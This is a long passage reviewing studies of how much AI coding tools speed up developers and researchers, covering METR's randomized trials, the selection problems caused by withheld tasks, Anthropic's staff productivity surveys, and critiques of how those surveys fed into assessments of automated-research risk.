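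Two participants offered other explanations. Burckhardt, in *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, writes that he too had estimated a speedup of 20% to 30%. He suggests that people judge by what they remember most easily, and that they remember an agent building a working tool in seconds better than the many dull moments spent checking and correcting its small mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that Quentin Anthony, one of the few developers whom AI made faster, compares AI to a button that gives a quick dopamine hit and occasionally solves the whole problem, so people keep pressing it even when the chance of success is small. The trial didn't test either idea. Nate Rush, who led it with Joel Becker, acknowledged in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work does not fully explain the gap.

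The developers had some idea which tasks AI would help with more, even though they misjudged how much it would help overall. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had forecast that it would save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they had expected smaller savings. If this holds elsewhere, surveys could be better at identifying the tasks that benefit most from AI than at estimating the total speedup. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from splitting a small sample into three.

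The gap between how much people think AI speeds them up and how much it does varies between trials, although some people have used the gap in METR's trial to correct other surveys. In the web server trial of 2022, Copilot users underestimated how much time they had saved. METR's trial shows that competent people can misjudge even whether AI made them faster or slower on work they have just done, but one trial can't show how large the error will be for another group of people or another tool.

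The trial led METR to conclude at the time that it should be more pessimistic about using staff surveys to monitor the speedup inside AI companies. The result has probably also influenced answers to later surveys. When METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work, METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, and METR suspects they had findings like this one in mind.

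Telemetry that counted lines of code would also have been misleading, because it would have shown a productivity gain. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of forecast work. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.16), but taken at face value it means roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked, because work forecast to take an hour took 19% longer with AI than without it. The extra lines could be useful additions or just wordier code.

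### Where the extra time went

METR's reviewers labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. After discarding faulty or unreliable recordings, they had 84 hours covering 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often.

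Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of developers' time and waiting for it took about 4%, or about 11 and 5 minutes of a task that lasts 119 minutes with AI. Developers also spent time prompting and sitting idle, so any time they saved on coding and searching did not make up for the time added by these activities. The reviewers labelled shorter recordings first, so the proportions could be different for long tasks.

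Developers could have stopped using AI as soon as it slowed them down, so their continued use needs explaining. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI. Someone who believes that AI saves time will keep using it where it doesn't. There is good evidence that the developers were over-optimistic, but the trial did not vary their expectations, so it is an inference that over-optimism contributed to the slowdown.

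Developers' familiarity with the code is the cause of the slowdown with the most direct numerical support. Developers rated their experience with each type of task from 1 to 5, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 and on tasks for which they expected to need little documentation. METR collected these ratings only for the later half of the tasks. Developers' comments also support this explanation. One who had never worked with Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when code changes, thought AI had saved him three hours. Another said that no agent could beat him in the specialised part of the project he maintained.

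The other three causes concern what the AI could do in these projects:

- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI made stray changes in unrelated places. METR has no comparison with small projects in the trial, so this rests on their comments and on earlier research.
- AI output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got in Cursor. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour on an attempt with AI before he threw the code away and did the task by hand.
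- Much of what developers knew about their projects was not written down. A maintainer might remember that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it, while the model has no way of knowing this.

Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative. The trial was too small to compare many subgroups reliably, and the causes overlap. For example, a developer who has spent years on a large project works quickly without AI and also knows a lot about the project that isn't written down.

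METR also considered whether developers had traded speed for some other benefit. Some found that work with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Others may have done more than the task required because AI made additions easy. But developers who reported such additions had a smaller slowdown than the rest, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation for the slowdown. The quality of the work did not seem to differ much either. Changes after review took an average of 15 minutes when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not, a difference that chance could explain.

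### Domenic Denicola's nineteen tasks

Domenic Denicola maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He took part in the trial on weekends in March and April 2025 and worked through 19 tasks in about 31 hours, with AI allowed on nine of them. One of those nine was to find out why some tests ran slowly, which he expected to take half an hour but took more than four hours. Another, writing many new tests, took over four hours instead of the one he expected.

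He doesn't treat these overruns as proof, because his forecasts were also far off on tasks without AI. One bug that he expected to take 20 minutes took 6, and another task took 90 minutes instead of 60. No single developer can tell from such cases how long a task would have taken if it had been randomly assigned to the other condition.

The problems he describes resemble the causes METR identified. The agent did not follow the project's conventions for tests, even with many examples in neighboring folders, and he had to keep refining his instructions. Eventually it would write three or four tests in a row correctly, then go wrong in some strange way, and he would have to restart it. He also expected models to be good at turning web standards into code, since the standards are written almost like programs, but they tended to rely on outdated versions from their training data. In a long exchange,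 one of Google's Gemini models kept generating arguments for a constant that does not exist in the standard.

Even so, working with AI felt faster to him at the time. He made a game of repetitive tasks, trying to get the agent to do everything with as little help as possible, and enjoyed this more than writing similar code over and over. On tasks without AI, he just programmed, in code he knew well. When he looked back through his notes, he was not surprised that AI had slowed him down.

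### Few developers and little practice with Cursor

Critics pointed out that 16 developers are a small sample. But the number of tasks matters too, and each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers can't explain the result. METR estimates that 12 of the 16 were slower with AI, but the estimates for individuals are rough, and the number of tasks each contributed ranged from 2 to 28. Burckhardt, who defends the design, calculates that the result would be extremely unlikely if AI gave a speedup of 40%. This is a good argument against the experts' forecasts, but a weaker one against an effect close to zero.

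A more specific objection is that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so the trial measured beginners if agents take long practice to use well. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours. Becker and colleagues reply that developers who already knew Cursor had a similar slowdown, and that leaving out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI makes little difference. They also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The experts still predicted a large speedup after hearing a preliminary count that only 25% of the developers knew Cursor. Burckhardt and Denicola both doubt that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown.

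These replies leave open whether people improve after much longer practice. Only two developers in the trial are known to have had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, too few to settle the question. At publication METR knew of only one, who had taken about 25% less time with AI. The second later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduces the apparent gain for experienced users to roughly zero.

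According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Anthony's tasks took 38% less time with AI. He attributes the general slowdown to how people use the tools rather than to their programming ability, and he thinks many treat AI as a magic bullet. He may have had a skill that most participants lacked, or he may have been lucky, since someone in a group of 16 will always have the best result.

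The experiment may have changed how people worked. Several developers said they had sometimes overused AI because they were in a study about it, and Burckhardt admits to being overeager. Becker and colleagues asked everyone whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. The paper's text reports no clear difference between these groups, but according to a figure caption, the slowdown was greater among those who experimented or used AI as much as they could.

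METR paid developers by the hour, which gave them no reason to hurry, but it feared that a bonus for each finished task would encourage rushed work. The rate was the same with and without AI, so hourly pay could bias the comparison only if it lengthened work with AI more than work without it. That is possible, because developers have more chances to get distracted while waiting for an agent, and the recordings show more idle time when AI was allowed.

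### One kind of work and one generation of tools

The projects were unusual, as Becker and colleagues agree, and they write that their results are consistent with a large speedup on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The tasks in the study were also shorter than the developers' usual work and excluded code review and design discussions. Much of AI research involves new code for a single experiment, which only has to work well enough to give an answer. Such code lacks several of the features that probably made AI unhelpful in the trial. But large AI companies also have big, old codebases and engineers who know them well.

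Developers have since changed how they use AI. Burckhardt objects that recording his screen and tracking time for one task kept him in "supervision mode", watching the agent when he could have done something else. He later switched to Claude Code, which he lets run in the background while he attends a meeting or reviews a colleague's code. Denicola expects more from running several agents in parallel than from working with one. A developer who works this way may finish more tasks in a day even if each takes as long as before, and time per task does not measure that gain.

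Becker and colleagues also expected better models to help. In early tests, agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for projects in the trial without human help, but they typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A model that handled those parts reliably would save developers much of the correction they had to do in 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 to follow how AI's effect on developers was changing, and by February 2026 it thought AI was probably speeding them up more than it had a year earlier.

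## METR's second trial and the developers who would not work without AI

In the trial METR began in August 2025, tasks took less time with AI, but METR does not trust the estimate. Some developers had come to dislike working without AI so much that they refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) gives the figures and the reasons for doubting them.

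### A larger trial at a third of the pay

The second trial followed much the same procedure as the first. It had 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks, up from 16 developers and 246 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

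| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

A negative figure means less time, though METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects online posts that claimed METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Those posts left out the 47 new developers, who made up most of the sample, and the intervals, both of which include zero.

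The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger than the evidence that AI now saves time. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the returning developers' −18% is about 2.3 standard errors below the first trial's +19%, if the two results are independent. But the +19% covers all 16 original developers, while the −18% covers only the ten who agreed to return and do about half their tasks without AI for a third of the original pay.

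The new developers gained less than the returning ones, even though METR had thought AI might help more on small, new projects. The difference may be due to chance, because the two estimates are only about one standard error apart.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR's main concern is that a growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they chose. One developer who was invited back from the first trial felt torn between wanting to help and liking to use AI. METR (2026) thinks developers turned the study down mainly because they expected more from AI than before, but that the lower pay probably contributed. The trial can't separate the two causes because pay and expectations changed at the same time.

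Developers who did join could still keep tasks out of the trial. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because having one assigned to the no-AI group would be painful.

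Random assignment can't correct for these omissions, because it makes the two groups comparable on average only for the tasks that developers submit.

A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that AI saves a developer 10% of the time on 60% of their tasks and 60% of the time on the other 40%, and that all the tasks would take equally long by hand. The average saving is then

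0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%

If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI saves the most, 80 out of every 100 tasks enter the trial, 60 with the small saving and 20 with the large one. The trial finds an average saving of

(60 × 10% + 20 × 60%) / 80 = 22.5%

The developer works 1.43 times as fast with AI, but the trial's estimate is 1.29x. If one developer in five saves 60% on every task and refuses to take part, while the other four are like the developer above, the average saving is 36%, but the trial's estimate is still 22.5%. With more participants of the same kind, the confidence interval would narrow around 22.5% and eventually exclude the true value of 36%.

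Developers had withheld tasks in METR's first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he didn't submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new projects because small, well-defined tasks seemed a better fit for the study. He thought AI might have helped more with those projects, so the first trial may have overstated the slowdown across all of its developers' work. If withholding became more common by the second trial, as METR believes, comparing the two results understates how much AI's effect improved.

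### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. This holds if AI saves the most time for the developers and tasks missing from the trial. METR has evidence about what those developers expected and preferred, but it didn't measure how fast they worked. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, although AI had slowed them down on average. Some people may refuse to give up AI because they find working with it more pleasant.

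But developers in the first trial had some idea which tasks AI would help with more. If the same was true in the second trial, the tasks they withheld would tend to be ones where AI saves an unusual amount of time. The trial then probably underestimated the speedup, as METR suggests, although developers' reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence of how large the bias is. METR expects the bias to be somewhat limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, but adds that the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI.

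Task substitution would make the value uplift uncertain even with a complete set of tasks. Some developers told METR that they now choose different types of tasks, ones that suit AI agents.

### Unfinished tasks and several agents at once

METR found other problems that it judged less severe. Developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. The finished tasks in the two groups may therefore differ, even though tasks were assigned at random. If developers mostly abandon tasks that turn out to be hard without AI, the finished no-AI tasks will be the quicker ones, and AI will look less useful than it is. Adjusting for developers' forecasts helps only as far as they foresaw the difficulty.

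Some developers also had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent it also takes an hour from start to finish, but needs only 30 minutes of the developer's attention. A developer who runs two agents side by side can finish two such tasks in an hour, twice as many as by hand. If they record an hour for each task, the trial shows no speedup. If they record only the 30 minutes of attention, it shows the correct 2x. In practice, switching between tasks takes time too, and developers may not remember how they divided an hour.

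Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. METR does not report which condition produced better work, so this difference could bias the estimate either way.

### A reanalysis of the published data

In March 2026 a pseudonymous author, TFD, used METR's public task data to study how much the effect of AI varied between tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* begins with the same kind of regression as METR's first trial, adjusting for developers' forecasts. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by 6%.

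TFD compared tasks on which developers had forecast that AI would save at least 60 minutes with the rest. The estimated saving was 12% on the first group and 5% on the second. TFD tried several approaches and chose the 60-minute cut-off partly because it seemed to give a larger difference. Long tasks are also more likely to meet the cut-off, so the comparison mixes the expected benefit of AI with the length of the task.

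TFD compared developers using a mixed-effects model, which estimates each person's usual pace and how much AI changes it, but pulls estimates based on little data towards the average. The average saving in this model was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. TFD gives no confidence intervals for these estimates.

TFD then tried to estimate how much the missing work could matter. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing, and that AI's effect on them is near the top of what the data show, using the seven-point gap between the two groups for tasks and the 25% estimate for developers. This gives an overall saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large speedup and does not present the figure as a best guess. Half is also a high estimate for missing tasks, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share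 of tasks they withheld.

If the withheld tasks resemble those on which developers expected to save an hour or more, including them would hardly change the result. With one withheld task for every four submitted, and a 12% saving on the withheld ones, the average saving would rise from 6% to about 7%. METR's estimate can be far too low only if AI helps much more with the missing work than with most of the work in the trial. The developer who compared two hours with 20 described such tasks, but nobody measured how long they took.

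### Shorter trials with better pay

METR's February post lists several ways to continue the research, including shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for months might do so for a few days. Researchers could also check more closely that participants finish their tasks and record their time properly.

The extra cost would be considerable, since 800 tasks averaging two hours each would cost about $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. A short trial could also make it easier for developers to withhold tasks, since they could put off a daunting one until the following week. Researchers could reduce this problem by drawing tasks at random from a project's existing list instead of letting developers pick them, but developers might then be less willing to join.

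### One research task for everyone

Another option is to give all participants the same task, as Google did, so that nobody can withhold the tasks AI helps with most. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) objects that studies with assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more done in their actual work.

METR has since piloted a version of this design in which nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, participants were randomly assigned to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a particular purpose.) Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with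 Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

The 1.8x is therefore the speedup from using a newer model instead of an older one. It can't be compared with the 1.22x and 1.04x from the trial with open-source developers, where the alternative was to work without AI. To estimate the full effect of Fable 5 on this task, METR would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI.

The task is much closer to AI research than most open-source maintenance is, and its result can be measured and steadily improved. But a speedup calculated from the time needed to reach a given result depends on how quickly progress slows. If participants with Opus 4.6 made most of their gains early and then improved the script only slightly, a small advantage in quality could appear as a large saving in time. The note reports a pilot, and METR describes its research notes as unpolished and less thoroughly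 reviewed than its other research.

### All or nothing for each developer

METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, which would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks. It would also suit people who run several agents at once, because researchers could measure everything a developer finishes in a week instead of dividing each hour between tasks.

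More developers would probably refuse to join a trial that required half of its participants to give up AI completely. Those assigned to work without it might also drop out or use it anyway. METR expects this design to make the problem of missing developers worse and the results less precise.

Randomizing developers instead of tasks loses precision because some developers are faster than others. A group that happens to contain faster developers looks faster whether or not AI helps, whereas randomizing tasks lets METR compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. Google's trial, which randomized 96 engineers and gave them one task each, had an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. METR's interval for its 47 new developers runs from 15% less to 9% more, which is less than half as wide on the logarithmic scale that both analyses use. Randomizing tasks explains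 only part of that difference, because METR also had many tasks from each person.

Large companies can recruit enough people to make up for the lost precision, but METR would find that hard. Murphy-Hill and colleagues observe that studies in which developers bring their own work tend to be small, citing one with 19 participants and METR's, with 16.

### Records of ordinary work

Researchers can use observational data to study developers who would never agree to stop using AI. The data range from broad totals, such as the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code (about 4%, according to a figure cited in METR's February post), to transcripts of individual sessions. To estimate an effect from these data, researchers need another comparison in place of the no-AI group.

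*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) estimates the effect of AI by comparing companies that adopted it at different times. Its data cover 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The method, staggered difference-in-differences, compares the change in output at firms that have just adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that haven't yet. If output rises by 15% at the adopters and by 5% at the others, the method attributes the 10-point difference to AI. This is valid only if output would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which may not hold if, for example, firms tend to adopt AI just as they start a major project.

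Chen and Stratton find that AI assistants and agents both raise coding productivity, but the gains don't fully carry over to firms' software output. With agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR's trials measure the time developers spend on their own tasks, including changes reviewers ask for, but not the extra time reviewers spend. A company could therefore gain less than a trial of individual tasks suggests.

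Comparisons between AI tools have a similar selection problem. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* criticises studies that compare how often projects accept pull requests from different coding agents, because people choose which agent and model to use. A difference in acceptance rates may come from the model, the tool or the users.

METR also plans to keep testing what agents can do on their own. These evaluations don't need anyone to work without AI, but they can't show how much faster a person works with an agent's help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models and report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that evaluating agents this way is also becoming more difficult.

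### Asking people again

METR became somewhat more hopeful about questionnaires after the second trial. It still warned that self-reported speedups can be unreliable, but thought carefully chosen questions could be useful when combined with studies of how people spend their time. It later surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the value of their work.

METR's investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026 also relied on existing records and people's accounts instead of a trial. According to the report Zvi quotes, METR had access to internal benchmark scores, counts of code and pull requests, spending on AI agents and staff surveys, and it conducted about 15 interviews. Staff reported dramatic uplift, but METR found their answers hard to interpret.

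OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the most capable coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers didn't have to estimate how long their work would take without AI, but they did have to imagine how badly they would manage without it, and the trade was hypothetical. The developers who turned down METR's study actually gave up $50 an hour for work on their own projects. Their choice is better evidence than a hypothetical trade of how much people want to keep using AI, but it doesn't measure how much faster AI makes them.

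## Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has asked its engineers and researchers several times how much its Claude models help them. In August 2025 they reported an average productivity gain of 50%, and in March 2026 the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the models' help. Both the question and the respondents changed between these surveys, so the figures are a poor guide to how fast the benefit grew. Anthropic has also asked small groups of staff whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, and used their answers to judge the risk from automated research.

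### 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Its best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. About one in seven said Claude now more than doubled their productivity.

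These answers suggest that the gain grew mainly because people used Claude for more of their work. Suppose the 59% is a share of working time and the 50% applies to everything a person does. In 100 hours, a person would work 59 hours with Claude and 41 without it, and finish what would have taken 150 hours without Claude. The 59 hours with Claude would replace 109 hours without it, a speedup of about 1.85x. The same calculation for a year earlier gives 1.71x, not much lower. But Anthropic's wording could also mean that the 50% applies only to work done with Claude, in which case the overall gain would be about 30%.

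Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and experiments that would have taken too much effort to do by hand. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, this new work made up about 16% of everything they did. If that is a share of output, and staff now produce 150 units for every 100 they would produce without Claude, the new work accounts for 24 of those units, or almost half of the gain. The value of the gain therefore depends heavily on how much the new work was worth, which can't be determined from the survey answers.

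For nearly every type of task, people reported spending somewhat less time and producing much more. But some spent far longer on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written, or because they kept going with a problem they would once have dropped.

Anthropic acknowledges that the people who replied may not be typical. It got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels and another 64 from the 207 people it messaged directly (31%). People with strong opinions about Claude may have been the most willing to take part. Respondents were not anonymous and were describing their employer's product. The 2024 figures also rely on people's memory of how they worked a year earlier, so even the comparison within this one survey is uncertain.

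Anthropic cites METR's first trial as a reason for caution, but argues that its own staff may choose better when to use AI. Its staff said they tended not to give AI the kinds of work that METR had linked to the slowdown. But METR's developers could also choose when to use AI, and they still lost time on average. Anthropic also finds the 50% figure roughly consistent with a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer when it adopted Claude Code. The pull request count has the same problem with new and minor work as the survey.

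### Surveys for new models

AI companies usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 both draw on surveys of fewer than 20 staff. For Opus 4.6, 16 people estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (2x) and a mean of 152% (2.52x).

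In such a small group, one answer can change the mean a lot. If only one person answered 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%. In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave perhaps a 15% to 20% "total factor speed up", up from 5% six months earlier. He seems to have meant the effect on all of the company's work, so his estimate and the staff's could both be right.

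In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later made available only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced around 4x as much as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic's system card for the model gives a geometric mean, also about 4x, and reports that answers varied widely. A geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, gives very high answers less influence than an ordinary mean does. For answers of 2x, 2x and 16x, the geometric mean is 4x and the ordinary mean is 6.7x.

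| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result | As a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers in research and product teams | Productivity gain from Claude | Average +50% | 1.5x |
| Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | 16 staff | Productivity gain from Opus 4.6 | Median +100%, mean +152%, range 30% to 700% | 2x, 2.52x, 1.3x to 8x |
| March 2026 | 130 staff in research teams | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway | Median and geometric mean about 4x | 4x |

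The reported benefit of AI, shown in the last column, more than doubled in seven months. Better models probably explain part of the rise, but differences between the surveys may also have contributed. The March poll covered only research teams, while the August survey included people who build products. The March poll also compared Mythos Preview with no AI, whereas the August survey asked about the benefit of Claude, and someone who gives up Claude could switch to another company's model. Finally, the August figure is an average and the March figure is a median.

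Respondents to the March question were supposed to leave out projects they took on only because AI made them easy, which avoids one source of exaggeration. But they could still count extra output within a project. A researcher who now runs ten versions of an experiment instead of three has more than tripled her output, but she may learn only a little more from the extra seven.

By June 2026 Anthropic expected that the true uplift in March had been "somewhat lower" than 4x, but it did not give a corrected figure. It noted that many respondents may not have thought carefully about their own biases or the details of the question, and that METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still found it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff did their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

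### METR's review of the February survey

The surveys for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also asked whether the model could replace staff. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 people. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this argument. (METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models, published later, has almost the same title.)

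METR obtained the survey questions from Anthropic. It considers the most important one to be whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the tools and other software around the model. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered a 1% chance as well as a 45% chance, so the risk could still be serious even if all 16 respondents chose it. METR suggests adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

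METR thinks it plausible that the survey's wording also led staff to understate what the model could do. The title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", refers to AI Safety Level 4, a tier in Anthropic's safety policy that brings stricter requirements. The survey opened with a statement in bold that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

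Five of the 16 did not give the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic also selectively followed up with people whose answers implied higher risk, so it could correct mistakes that overstated the model's capabilities but not those that understated them.

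The Risk Report stated that none of the five participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up. METR (2026) objected in its original review, which it summarised on May 8, that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR also wrote an updated review, which assumed that Anthropic would correct the statement and add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements.

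METR rates the follow-up, the wording and the small number of respondents as minor issues. It considers the lack of finer answer options and Anthropic's heavy reliance on a survey more serious. METR's own trials had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work, and it especially doubts that they can judge how much they could get out of a model they have barely used. For future surveys, METR wants Anthropic to include more people and describe how long they had used the model.

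METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons from outside the Risk Report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a whole field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to rely on. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review, but Anthropic let METR publish it without redactions.

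METR also points out that a model can greatly speed up researchers without replacing them. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become much faster even though no model could do the whole job. A survey about replacing staff could miss this acceleration, which a survey about productivity might detect.

The two kinds of survey are probably biased in different directions. The faults METR found could make Opus 4.6 look less capable than it was, and a dangerous model look safe. People tend to overestimate their own speed, as in METR's first trial, although the programmers in the 2022 web server trial underestimated theirs. Overestimates would make AI research appear to be accelerating more than it is. Nobody knows how large either error is at Anthropic, so one can't be used to correct the other.

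In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic did not discuss the answers with respondents this time, though it suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections on March 25.

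The survey also influenced Anthropic's decision less than the February one did. The company concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold mainly because, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The official responsible for its scaling policy based this judgement on conversations with employees and observation of their work, which Anthropic concedes is hard to show to outsiders.

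### Greenblatt's doubts about the 4x figure

The Mythos Preview system card gave the 4x figure but not the wording of the question or the number of respondents. In Redwood Research's critique, Greenblatt complains that the figure was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model sped up AI research, and that it was compatible with a very radical situation. If the 4x was a serial labor acceleration, staff without AI would have to work four times as fast to get the same amount done.

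Greenblatt considers that very unlikely. His own guess for serial labor acceleration is about 1.55x, or about 1.75x for research engineering alone, though he has little confidence in either number. He also believes Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would choose a number closer to 1.5x than 4x. He has talked to some of them about it, but readers can't check his estimate any more easily than they can check the poll.

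The two figures can both be right if they refer to different amounts of work. Suppose a researcher spends half of her 40-hour week coding, and AI makes her four times as fast at it. The coding now takes 5 hours instead of 20, so the week's work takes 25 hours, an overall speedup of 1.6x. She might well answer 4x if she was thinking of the coding. Task substitution could widen the gap further.

Greenblatt's forecast depends heavily on which figure is correct. If he became convinced that 4x was the serial labor acceleration, his median estimate for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", a milestone in the automation of programming, would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. The estimate would change mainly because he would conclude that AI was already much further along than he had thought, and very little because of the faster progress itself.

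He asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to say what it and its leaders believe the speedup is. He would prefer an outside organisation to run such surveys in the same way at several AI companies. If Anthropic does not take the results seriously, he would prefer that it say so or leave them out of its system cards.

METR and Greenblatt disagree somewhat about whom to survey. METR wants a larger sample, while Greenblatt cares more about finding employees who understand the different notions of uplift than about getting an unbiased sample. His approach would reduce the number of people who answer 4x while thinking only of coding. But people who have studied the question have also read the same trials and forecasts, so their answers may partly repeat what they read. METR suspects this happened with its own staff.

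Anthropic later published more about the poll in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed the detail. Anthropic also described the question as one about output on existing kinds of projects, which made clear that the poll did not directly estimate serial labor acceleration.

### How much uplift would double the pace of progress?

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used the 4x figure to argue that the model had not reached the threshold of doubling the pace of progress. Progress speeds up less than researchers do, because promising ideas have to be tested at large scale, which takes computing power. Anthropic combined the survey result with its estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and concluded that the overall speedup was below 2x. It estimated that reaching 2x in this way would require an uplift about ten times as large, or roughly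 40x.

Greenblatt's formula for converting labor into overall progress gives a very different result, with progress doubling when labor is multiplied by about 5.3. The first row below applies the formula to his own guess and the last row applies it to Anthropic's 40x, both with computing power unchanged.

| Serial labor acceleration | Research progress | Overall pace of AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
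| 1.55x | 1.27x | 1.18x |
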